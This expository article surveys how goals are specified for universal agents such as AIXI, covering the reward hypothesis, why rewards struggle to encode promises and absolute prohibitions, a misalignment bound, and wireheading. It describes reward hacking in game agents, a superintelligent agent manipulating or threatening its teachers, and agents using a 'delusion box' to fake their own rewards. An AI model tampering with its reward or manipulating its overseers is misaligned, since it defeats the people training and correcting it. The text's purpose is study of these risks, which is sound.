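# Specifying the values of universal artificial intelligence agents

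## What is a universal agent, and where does its goal enter?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. It assigns some probability to every computable way the world might respond to its actions, revises those probabilities with experience, and takes the action with the highest expected value. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. It combines sequential decision theory, which covers how to act when the probabilities of future events are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which supplies probabilities when they are unknown. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a definition of ideal general intelligence and as a limiting case for reasoning about agents that could exist.

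The theory specifies how a universal agent pursues a goal, but not what the goal should be or in what terms to write it down. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from the problem that, except in special cases, designers know "neither the utility function nor the environment" in advance. In his model, the agent receives a number called the reward along with its other perceptions, and it maximises the sum of these numbers. The model handles both unknowns together by treating the rule that produces the rewards as part of the environment, which the agent has to learn.

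### Actions, percepts and environments

In each cycle $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$. In the standard setting, the percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$ consists of an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$, and a policy $\pi$ is a function that takes any history and returns the next action. Hutter uses the complete history in place of the "state" in ordinary reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards). No history ever repeats, so the theory doesn't need the usual assumption that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future.

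Legg and Hutter (2007) give a small example in *Universal Intelligence*. In each cycle, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads, winning both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is 1 or 0. With fair coins, the guess "one head" succeeds half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one head. With heavily biased coins, a good policy uses the record of past tosses to detect the bias and switch guesses.

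An environment $\nu$ is a rule for producing percepts in response to the agent's actions. $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \ldots a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which $\nu$ assigns no probability. Environments must be chronological, meaning that a percept may depend on past actions but not on future ones.

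One technicality matters later. If $\nu$ were an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of all possible next percepts would add up exactly to the probability of the percepts so far. The theory asks for less:

$$\sum_{x} \nu(e_{1:t}\,x \,\|\, a_{1:t+1}) \;\leq\; \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

where $x$ runs over the possible next percepts. A function that satisfies this inequality is a semimeasure. Suppose a sequence of percepts has probability 0.5, and its only two possible continuations have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The missing 0.1 is the semimeasure loss at that point, which some authors interpret as the chance that the agent dies there. Probability can go missing because each environment is in effect a program, and some programs eventually stop producing predictions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm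 can identify the programs that keep producing predictions forever, so an agent that considers all programs has to include the ones that stop.

### Belief over all computable environments

The agent does not know which environment it faces, and it needs some starting weight for each candidate. AIXI takes that weight from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print $x$. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. Similarly, $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment $\nu$, and the universal prior gives $\nu$ the weight

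$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The exact lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. The weighting is a formal version of Ockham's razor, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule "add two" predicts 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. The data fit both rules equally well, so the first gets more weight only because it is shorter. The second keeps a little weight in case it turns out to be right.

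The weighted sum of all environments in the class $\mathcal{M}$ is the universal mixture $\xi$, which serves as the agent's belief:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of all chronological semimeasures whose values some program can approximate from below. The agent learns by Bayesian updating. After a history, the weight of $\nu$ is its old weight times the probability $\nu$ assigned to the observed percepts, divided by the probability $\xi$ assigned to them. A deterministic program that predicted different percepts gets weight zero. Hutter shows that if the true environment is computable, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that occurs. This does not guarantee good action, since an agent may learn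 exactly what follows from the actions it takes but little about those it never tries.

### The decision rule

The agent receives rewards over many cycles, so it needs a discount function, a list of weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ with a finite sum that sets how much each cycle's reward counts. The usual choice is geometric, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred away, so the agent in effect plans about twenty cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for every such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They also consider weights of $1/t^2$, under which the distance the agent plans ahead grows in proportion to its age. No scheme is uniquely correct, so the designer writes a small part of the goal directly into the agent by choosing how much near rewards count relative to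 distant ones.

The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[\sum_t \gamma_t r_t\big]$, up to a normalising constant. AIXI is the policy that maximises this value when $\xi$ takes the place of $\nu$. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and no discounting within it, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule in one line:

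$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal computer, $q$ is a program that simulates a possible environment on $U$, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. The last sum is the universal mixture again, written in terms of programs, and runs over every program that, given the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, outputs exactly the percepts $o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m$. The square bracket contains the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life. Each $\sum$ averages over what the agent might perceive in a cycle, each $\max$ selects the best action for that cycle given what the agent will have perceived by then, and $\arg\max$ returns the action that begins the best plan. The maxima and sums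 alternate because later choices may depend on earlier percepts.

### Where the goal sits

In that line, only the bracket $r_t + \cdots + r_m$ specifies the goal. Each $r$ comes from the percept, so the environment supplies it. Legg and Hutter consider building the goal into the agent instead, but this would limit each agent to one task. They also consider explaining the goal in language, but this requires an agent that already understands language. Even dogs, which are fairly clever, learn much more from treats than from explanations. A reward signal needs no prior understanding. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always maximises reward, but in a broad sense the goal is whatever earns reward, which the environment determines. Hutter had given a blunter reason in 2003, saying that people will be part of the environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

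"Environment" therefore covers more than physics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, describes an AIXI environment as a combination of dynamics and a reward function. The agent knows neither at first. It begins by favoring simple versions of both and updates its beliefs about them together.

A toy case shows the mechanism. Suppose that only two environments are still possible, with weights 2/3 and 1/3 (the second needs one more bit of program than the first), and that one choice remains. Action A earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Action B earns 0.4 in the first and 1 in the second. Then

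$$V(A) = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 \approx 0.667, \qquad V(B) = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = 0.6,$$

and the agent takes A. Now let an observation arrive, before the choice, that the first environment could not have produced. Its weight falls to 0 and the other's rises to 1, so A is worth 0, B is worth 1, and the agent takes B. It would have taken much less to change the decision. The two actions tie when the first environment has weight 0.625, and any observation more than 1.2 times as likely in the second environment as in the first pushes the weight below that. The agent would also pay to find out. A free look that settled the matter would let it collect 1 either way, so AIXI would give up as much as a third of a unit of reward for the look. It explores without any separate instruction to be curious.

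This arithmetic is the same however the two environments differ. They might have different physics, or the same physics but different people giving the rewards, with one group approving of A and the other of B. AIXI therefore handles uncertainty about what its operators value in the same way as uncertainty about whether a door is locked. Each reward it receives is both evidence about what they value and a quantity to maximise.

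The formula has no term for a state of the world. A program $q$ may or may not contain structure that corresponds to a chessboard or a person, but the rule uses only its output. In Hutter's account of the agent's knowledge, any ontology (any division of the world into kinds of things) is implicit in the programs. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, count this as a defect. They point out that values in AIXI are only predicted rewards, and that a designer has nothing to attach a human value to, because each hypothesis is a single arbitrary program with no labelled parts. For example, if the agent is rewarded for every game of chess it wins, one program may compute the rewards from the position on the board and another from the keystrokes of the operator who enters the results. As long as the operator makes no mistakes, both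 programs output the same percepts and both stay in the mixture, weighted by length. The designer meant to reward wins on the board, but has no way to specify that in the formula.

### Intelligence without a particular goal

The same arrangement gives a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

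where $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1 (a condition that makes discounting unnecessary) and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does superbly in one rather complex environment and badly in nearly all others, so it scores below a crude learner that merely tabulates which actions have paid off after which observations. AIXI marks the upper end of the scale.

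AIXI scores highest only on average. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads permanently to either "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or "hell", where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no policy can do well in both. The average is taken over goals as well as environments, because each environment $\mu$ has its own rule for giving out reward. An agent's score therefore measures how well it would serve reward rules in general, and AIXI's score remains the highest whatever its operators later reward.

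### Why study an agent nobody can build

Like Kolmogorov complexity, AIXI is incomputable. A function is limit computable if some program can produce an endless series of guesses that approach the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter originally defined it, is not even limit computable. One reason is that when two actions have equal value, establishing that they are equal may take forever. The other is that the original definition of value assumes that the interaction never ends. An agent is limit computable if it settles for actions within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best and computes value recursively, cycle by cycle. Much cruder approximations can be run in practice. Hutter reports one that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker from rewards alone, without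 the rules.

The reason for using a universal agent to think about goals comes from a remark in Hutter's 2003 paper. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because a machine could search every line of play. It would not make driving a car or surviving in the wild trivial, because the difficulty there begins with saying exactly what the problem is. Specifying values looks like the second kind of difficulty, and studying an ideal agent with unlimited computation isolates it. By 2012 Hutter also claimed that, because AIXI is completely defined, social and ethical questions about it can be turned into mathematics. These include whether it would tamper with its own reward, whether it would manipulate its teacher, and whether it would treat people well or enslave them. He guessed at some of the answers and called the subject largely unexplored.

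Potapov and Rodionov are more guarded. They write that universal models are probably as far from efficient as efficient models are from universal. They prefer universal models because these permit general conclusions that "will probably remain valid for future real AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level ability. If a way of stating a goal goes wrong even for an agent with perfect inference and endless computing time, more intelligence will not fix it. It is less safe to infer that a goal that works for AIXI will work for a real agent, because some of AIXI's behaviour may come from the idealisation. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two machines that share only the tapes on which they exchange symbols, and neither can reach the other's working memory. A physical agent lacks this protection. AIXI also cannot consider itself part of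 the world, because it is incomputable and its hypotheses are all computable. Genewein and colleagues list this shortcoming alongside the wide gap between the theory and the way engineers now build AI systems.

Proposals for giving a universal agent better values mostly leave the prior over environments alone and change something else. In general form, the agent picks the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}[u],$$

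and AIXI is the case in which $u$ is the discounted sum of rewards. One can drop the reward and let $u$ be some other function of the history, as Wyeth and Hutter do in the hope of a "modular and user-specifiable utility function". One can change the domain of $u$, so that it scores states inside the agent's model of the world, or whole environments, and no longer only what the agent perceives. Or one can leave $u$ itself uncertain and have the agent form beliefs about the right one from experience. Potapov and Rodionov keep the reward, but only as a starting aid from which the agent learns to value states of the world directly.

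## Why is it hard to express ethics in a reward signal?

Hutter proposes that an agent get its values from its upbringing. His 2012 overview imagines a humanoid robot, like Honda's ASIMO, controlled by AIXI. Its reward combines its own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts, with rewards and punishments from one or more teachers. Without a teacher, the robot would soon run out of battery. Hutter thinks that quite crude teachers will be enough if their rewards generally point in the right direction, and that much of the robot's later conduct will depend on how people raise it. He expects that even suicide would depend on upbringing, since a robot raised to expect maximal reward forever after death would probably kill itself, while one raised to expect minimal reward probably would not.

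Hutter leaves open whether such a robot would be an egoist, a psychopath or friendly, with altruism as a kind of extended egoism. The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) closes by discussing whether people can build superintelligent agents, whether they inevitably will, and what might follow. In recent talks, Hutter has discussed ways of limiting such an agent, for example by giving it short-term goals or having it defer risky decisions to a mentor.

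Even if the agent never interferes with the reward or with the people who give it, the teachers still have to decide what to reward, and they have to turn everything they care about into one number per cycle.

### What the numbers leave out

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe the task as matching two utility functions. The true utility function $\dot u$ scores whole courses of events in the world according to the designer's preferences. The agent maximises its own utility function $\tilde u$, which scores histories and in the standard case is the discounted sum of rewards. They think a perfect match is unlikely when the designer writes a program for giving rewards before switching the agent on.

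The designer does not fully know $\dot u$. Moral philosophers have not agreed on what people want or should want. The designer also cannot write down everything they do know, because programs have bugs and computing power and programming time are limited. Everitt and Hutter borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the heat death of the universe. Most people find this future repulsive because it lacks variety and growth, but it would score well if the designer rewarded happiness and forgot to include variety and growth.

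Omissions cause trouble in much simpler cases. In the video game CoastRunners, the designers wanted the agent to win a boat race, but it scored more by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats as it went. In RoadRunner, an agent preferred to get killed at the end of the first level to avoid playing the harder second one. The designers knew what they wanted, but they rewarded something that usually goes along with it, and the agents found the exceptions. Everitt and Hutter treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

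A human teacher who gives rewards as events unfold avoids some of this. The teacher can react to the circling boat without having foreseen it, and can disapprove of something without being able to say why. This is the appeal of the upbringing Hutter describes, but a teacher can only react to what they see. Suppose a household robot promises a dying man, with nobody else in the room, that it will post a letter to his daughter. Whether the robot posts the letter or drops it in a bin, the owner comes home to a tidy house and gives a reward of 0.8. If AIXI predicts this, the promise has no effect on its choice, and the small effort of walking to the post office is enough to make it choose the bin.

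A reward program that reads the robot's own record of actions could detect that the robot had thrown the letter in the bin. But as Everitt and Hutter point out, such a program has access only to the agent's actions and observations, not to the state of the world. Suppose the robot hands the letter to a courier and gets a receipt. The daughter might then read the letter, or the courier might lose it without anyone ever finding out. The robot's history is the same in both cases, so every reward program must score them equally, even though the promise was kept only in the first.

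The best that any score of histories can do is to average over the possibilities. Everitt and Hutter define this average, which can be written

$$\bar u(h) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\dot u \mid h],$$

as the true utility to expect in the actual environment $\mu$, given the agent's history $h$. If a careful courier delivers 90 per cent of letters and a cheap one 50 per cent, and delivery is worth 1 and loss 0, then $\bar u$ is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. But a designer needs to know the delivery rates to reward the robot on this basis. One who doesn't know them might pay 1 for a receipt minus the courier's fee. With fees of 0.2 and 0.1, the careful courier earns the robot 0.8 and the cheap one 0.9, so it hires the cheap one.

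### Can rewards express every goal?

Suppose that the designer sees everything and knows exactly what they prefer. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that rewards are then always enough. His reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that this is trivially true if the goal is for the agent to follow one fixed rule that names an action for every state. The designer can give a reward of +1 for the named action and −1 for any other. This doesn't help with ethics, because the designer would already need to know the right action in every state.

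Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take a goal to be a ranking of lotteries over finite histories and work out what the ranking must be like for the hypothesis to hold. Four of their conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
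- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies all four conditions if and only if ranking by the expected value of some utility function $u$ on histories gives the same order. The designer can then easily turn $u$ into rewards. If $h$ is the history before step $t$, the reward for that step is the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

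The catch is that whoever pays must remember the whole history. Most work on reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest action and observation. For these, Bowling and colleagues prove that a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, is both necessary and sufficient in addition to the other four. It makes utility take the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

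where $t$ is now the step that comes first, $h$ is what follows it, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Subtracting this equation for two continuations A and B gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

So an opening step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can never reverse it.

A promise can reverse which of two actions is better. If nobody has asked a robot for anything, cleaning the kitchen may be better than walking to the post office. Once it has promised to post a letter, the walk is better, and no value of $\gamma(t)$ turns the first ranking into the second. Bowling and colleagues discuss a more abstract case with the same structure, in which an agent should act differently in two states, so the right action in one depends on what it does in the other. A common fix is to add the missing fact to the observation. If every observation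 listed the outstanding promises, the latest step would again contain everything that matters.

AIXI does not need the repair, because its rewards can depend on the whole history, including a promise made a thousand cycles ago. The fifth axiom therefore does not limit what those rewards can express. Wyeth and Hutter remark that results of this kind typically rely on Markov assumptions that do not apply to universal agents.

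Two practical limits remain. First, Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded observer may lack the memory to compute a reward that depends on the complete history. Second, AIXI's standard set-up restricts rewards to between 0 and 1 and fixes the discount weights in advance, whereas the differences $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, used as rewards, can have any size at any time. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the cycles after the hundredth contribute at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent, of the largest possible total. If a betrayal will be discovered only then, punishing it can lower the total reward the agent expects at the start by no more than that amount.

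### Values that resist ranking

Completeness is the axiom that moral philosophers are most likely to reject. Bowling and colleagues themselves mention justice and mercy as virtues that may be incomparable, which they distinguish from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between a just sentence and a merciful one would prefer whichever was slightly improved, but someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to after the improvement. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that reward functions can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values (values with no common measure), and recommends being open to other languages for describing goals.

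The AI researcher Bill Hibbard argues in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that an agent cannot decide between outcomes if it has no preference between them or if its preferences run in a circle. He concludes that utility maximisers cover every case in which an agent can decide. Hibbard is right that an agent has to do something, but it could pick arbitrarily between incomparable options or ask a person. A designer might prefer either to a made-up exchange rate between justice and mercy. AIXI doesn't distinguish "equally good" from "not comparable", since its rule compares only expected totals.

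### Prohibitions and rival theories as weights

Moral rules often take the form of constraints, which conflict with the other axioms. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate this with agents that must maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. In a moral version, an agent should do as much good as it can while keeping the expected number of broken promises to at most 0.5. Option A does 4 units of good and breaks no promise. Option B does 10 but is certain to break one, which violates the constraint, so A is better. Now suppose a coin is tossed, and on tails the agent's choice is replaced with C, which does no good and breaks no promise. Choosing A then does 2 units of good on average. Choosing B does 5 and breaks 0.5 promises on average, which satisfies the constraint, so B is now better. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

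This example arguably counts against the rule more than against the axiom, because few people think that a coin toss makes planning a betrayal acceptable. An absolute prohibition avoids this problem but violates continuity. Let A be keeping a promise and getting an apple, B keeping it and getting nothing, and C breaking it. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. No such mixture exists if going without the apple is better than accepting any chance of C, however small.

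A sum of rewards can only approximate an absolute prohibition, such as one on breaking promises, with a large penalty. If an apple adds 1 to the total and a broken promise subtracts 1,000, the agent will accept any risk of breaking the promise below one in a thousand to get the apple. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it. Because AIXI's rewards have a fixed range, a larger penalty also leaves a smaller part of the scale for everything else the designer cares about.

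Combining whole moral theories is harder still. Suppose a designer gives weight 0.6 to a theory that assigns some lie a value of +1 and weight 0.4 to another that assigns it −1, with honesty at 0 in both. The lie then scores $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the agent tells it. But the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem leaves the zero point and unit of a utility function arbitrary. Doubling every number in the second theory preserves all its rankings of lotteries, but the lie now scores $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so the agent tells the truth. The weights have no definite meaning until someone decides how a unit of one theory compares with a unit of the other, and neither theory determines this. An absolutist theory, which violates the theorem's continuity axiom, has no real-valued utility function to put in the sum.

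The designer could instead give the agent a list of numbers, one for each consideration. Bowling and colleagues cite work by Miura showing that Markov rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more goals than those with one. They add that expressing these extra goals always violates at least one of their axioms. AIXI's decision rule also maximises a single quantity, so the designer would have to specify how to rank the lists.

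### The Archimedean argument

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) traces a difficulty of this kind to the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which means that any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other number. The paper extends the idea to things that are not numbers with a relation "significantly less than", written $x \ll y$. A collection is Archimedean if every infinite chain $x_0 \ll x_1 \ll x_2 \ll \cdots$ eventually rises significantly above each member of the collection. A function $f$ measures the collection accurately if there is some fixed gap $r > 0$ such that $x \ll y$ exactly when $f(x) \leq f(y) - r$.

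Suppose a collection contains an endless chain $x_0 \ll x_1 \ll \dots$ and an item $y$ with $x_i \ll y$ for every $i$. If $f$ were an accurate real-valued measure of the collection, each step up the chain would add at least $r > 0$, so $f(x_n) \geq f(x_0) + nr$, which exceeds $f(y)$ once $n is large enough. But $x_n \ll y$ requires $f(x_n)$ to be at least $r$ below $f(y)$, so no such measure can exist.

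Alexander suggests that real numbers may be unable to represent ethical value. Jeremy Bentham wanted to measure all pleasures on one scale, but John Stuart Mill objected that people who know two pleasures may refuse to give up one for any quantity of the other. Alexander also considers a robotic surgeon that can choose from an endless series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. Real-valued penalties cannot reflect all of these differences, because penalties that kept rising by a significant amount would eventually exceed the penalty for killing the patient.

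The argument only works if the series is endless. With ten bad procedures, the designer can assign −1 to −10 and give death −11, which represents every difference correctly. With an endless series, the designer can assign $-\tfrac12, -\tfrac34, -\tfrac78$ and so on, with −1 for death. These rewards keep the order, but the differences between them shrink towards zero, and Alexander objects that they mislead the agent about how much worse each step is. Someone who thinks the steps do become less important would not find the rewards misleading.

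Alexander lists ethical value among his speculative examples. For readers who doubt these examples, he offers a mathematical task in which the agent earns applause for writing down theories of arithmetic, according to their logical strength. There is an endless chain of theories, each proving the consistency of the one before, and a further theory stronger than all of them. He admits that the task could be called contrived, but answers that a general intelligence could still understand and attempt it. The example shows that real-valued rewards cannot fit every conceivable task, but whether they can fit ethics still depends on whether Mill was right.

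Alexander also argues that a very large finite reward is not as good as an infinite one. In one example, a red button always gives a reward of 1, and a blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing otherwise. If the designer replaces infinity with a million, the blue button looks better at first. But after press number 1,048,576, the agent needs another 1,048,576 presses to get the next reward, and it would get more from the red button. The designer could make the rewards grow with the waiting times, but Alexander replies that this amounts to coding the right actions into the reward by hand, which is possible only because the example is so simple.

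Alexander suggests either telling the agent which actions or sequences are better than others, without using numbers, or drawing rewards from a richer number system. One such system is the formal Laurent series, which are expressions in powers of an infinitely small quantity. They are fairly concrete and can give a patient's death an infinite penalty, but Alexander proves that, like the real numbers, they cannot represent some orderings. The surreal numbers are a far larger system that includes infinite and infinitely small quantities of every order. He thinks they are more promising, though hardly practical.

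A finite penalty for death lets a universal agent trade the patient's life against other goods, but an infinite penalty would make it ignore those goods almost entirely. AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment that fits its experience, so every action carries some small probability of killing the patient. If the penalty for death is infinite, the agent will choose the action with the lowest probability of death, however small the difference and however much the patient suffers as a result. Other goods affect the choice only when actions are exactly tied on the probability of death, which will hardly ever happen.

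### How much can a mismatch cost?

Since a perfect match between the reward and the designer's values is unlikely, it would help to know how much harm a mismatch can do. Everitt and Hutter give a bound. They define the misalignment of an agent with starting policy $\pi$ as the expected distance between its utility function and the designer's, in the actual environment and given how the agent in fact behaves:

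$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\,|\tilde u - \bar u|\,\big].$$

They use $\bar u$ and not $\dot u$ because the agent can only respond to what its history reveals.

This distance depends on the units. Multiplying $\tilde u$ by 1,000 would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged but make the distance much larger. Everitt and Hutter therefore shift and rescale $\tilde u$ and $\bar u$ so that each has mean 0 and mean square 1 in the environment $\mu$. They do not fix the agent's policy when taking these averages. If they averaged only over the behaviour of the agent under study, its expected utility and the designer's would both be 0 by definition, and a bound relating them would be trivial.

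The derivation is short. Averaging $\bar u$ over histories gives the same result as averaging $\dot u$ over courses of events, because $\bar u$ is itself an average of $\dot u$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\dot u] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\bar u] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\tilde u] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\tilde u - \bar u] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\tilde u] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\,|\tilde u - \bar u|\,\big].$$

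The last step holds because the average of a quantity is never larger than the average of its absolute value. The agent's true value to the designer is therefore at least its expected utility in the actual environment, measured by its own standard, minus its misalignment.

The bound is exact in the courier example. Normalising with averages over an agent that hires either courier with equal probability turns the designer's utilities of 0.9 and 0.5 into +1 for the careful courier and −1 for the cheap one. The agent's utilities of 0.8 and 0.9 become −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its own utility therefore hires the cheap courier and scores +1 by its own standard. Its misalignment is 2, so the bound on its true value is −1, which equals the value the designer gets.

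If the agent is incompetent and hires the careful courier by mistake, it scores −1 by its own standard. Its misalignment is again 2, so the bound guarantees only −3, but the designer gets +1. Everitt and Hutter thought most AI systems of 2018 were in this position. Those systems' rewards would have had bad results if pursued to the extreme, but the systems were too limited to do so and were useful anyway. The bound can also be loose when errors in the reward cancel out. A reward that overrates some histories and underrates others by as much may leave the designer no worse off on average, but every error adds to the misalignment.

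A designer cannot compute the bound without knowing $\dot u$, which they were unable to write down. Low misalignment in one agent also does not guarantee low misalignment in a stronger agent with the same reward function, because misalignment is averaged over what the agent actually does. A weak agent may rarely reach the histories in which the reward differs from the designer's values. If those histories give high reward, a stronger agent will seek them out. Everitt and Hutter expect that for highly intelligent agents, true value will fall rapidly as misalignment grows.

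## Would a universal agent seize control of its own reward?

Hutter proposed training AIXI with teachers who reward good conduct. This works only as long as good conduct is the agent's best way to get rewards. The agent might do better by what researchers call wireheading, which means raising the reward by tampering with its source instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He saw it as a problem with any intelligence superior to ours and not with AIXI in particular. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

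### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the worry a precise form. They split the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the world, and a delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box to run. If the inner environment returns the observation $o^e_t$, the agent perceives

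$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Nobody tells the agent that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to think that such a box probably exists. They compare four universal agents that differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is a special case, programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, because even in a world without a box no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

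$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r},$$

which is about 0.83 for an average reward of 0.8. This is only an upper limit, since the calculation generously assumes that honest work earns the full reward of 1 wherever there is no box.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose three observations are enough to show success, but reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps. Faking the observations is worth at least $P/8$ and real success at most $1/1024$, so the agent cheats if $P$ exceeds $1/128$. It can cheat because Ring and Orseau defined its goal only in terms of observations, which the box can supply.

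The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next percept. It makes few errors in simple environments, so it programs the box to produce something simple, such as an endless row of zeros, and stops looking at the world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It tries to reach a history with the lowest possible probability under its prior, which means ruling out as many environments as it can. It cannot learn which inner environment lies behind the box from data it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent will not use the box consistently, and suggest that it may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that the agent's utility and discount functions are very specialised, whereas designers need a remedy that works for the many other things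 they might want an agent to do.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. The result for the reward-seeking agent is the hardest to avoid, because it follows almost directly from what the agent maximises. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, includes a small grid world with one tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors. Once the agent does so, every percept carries the largest reward the programming language can safely represent, about $10^{16}$, which is far more than the agent could earn by following the rules. The demonstration illustrates the incentive, but because its designers put the tile within reach, it is not evidence of how easily an agent could find or build such a shortcut in the real world.

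### Why a deluded agent might still be dangerous

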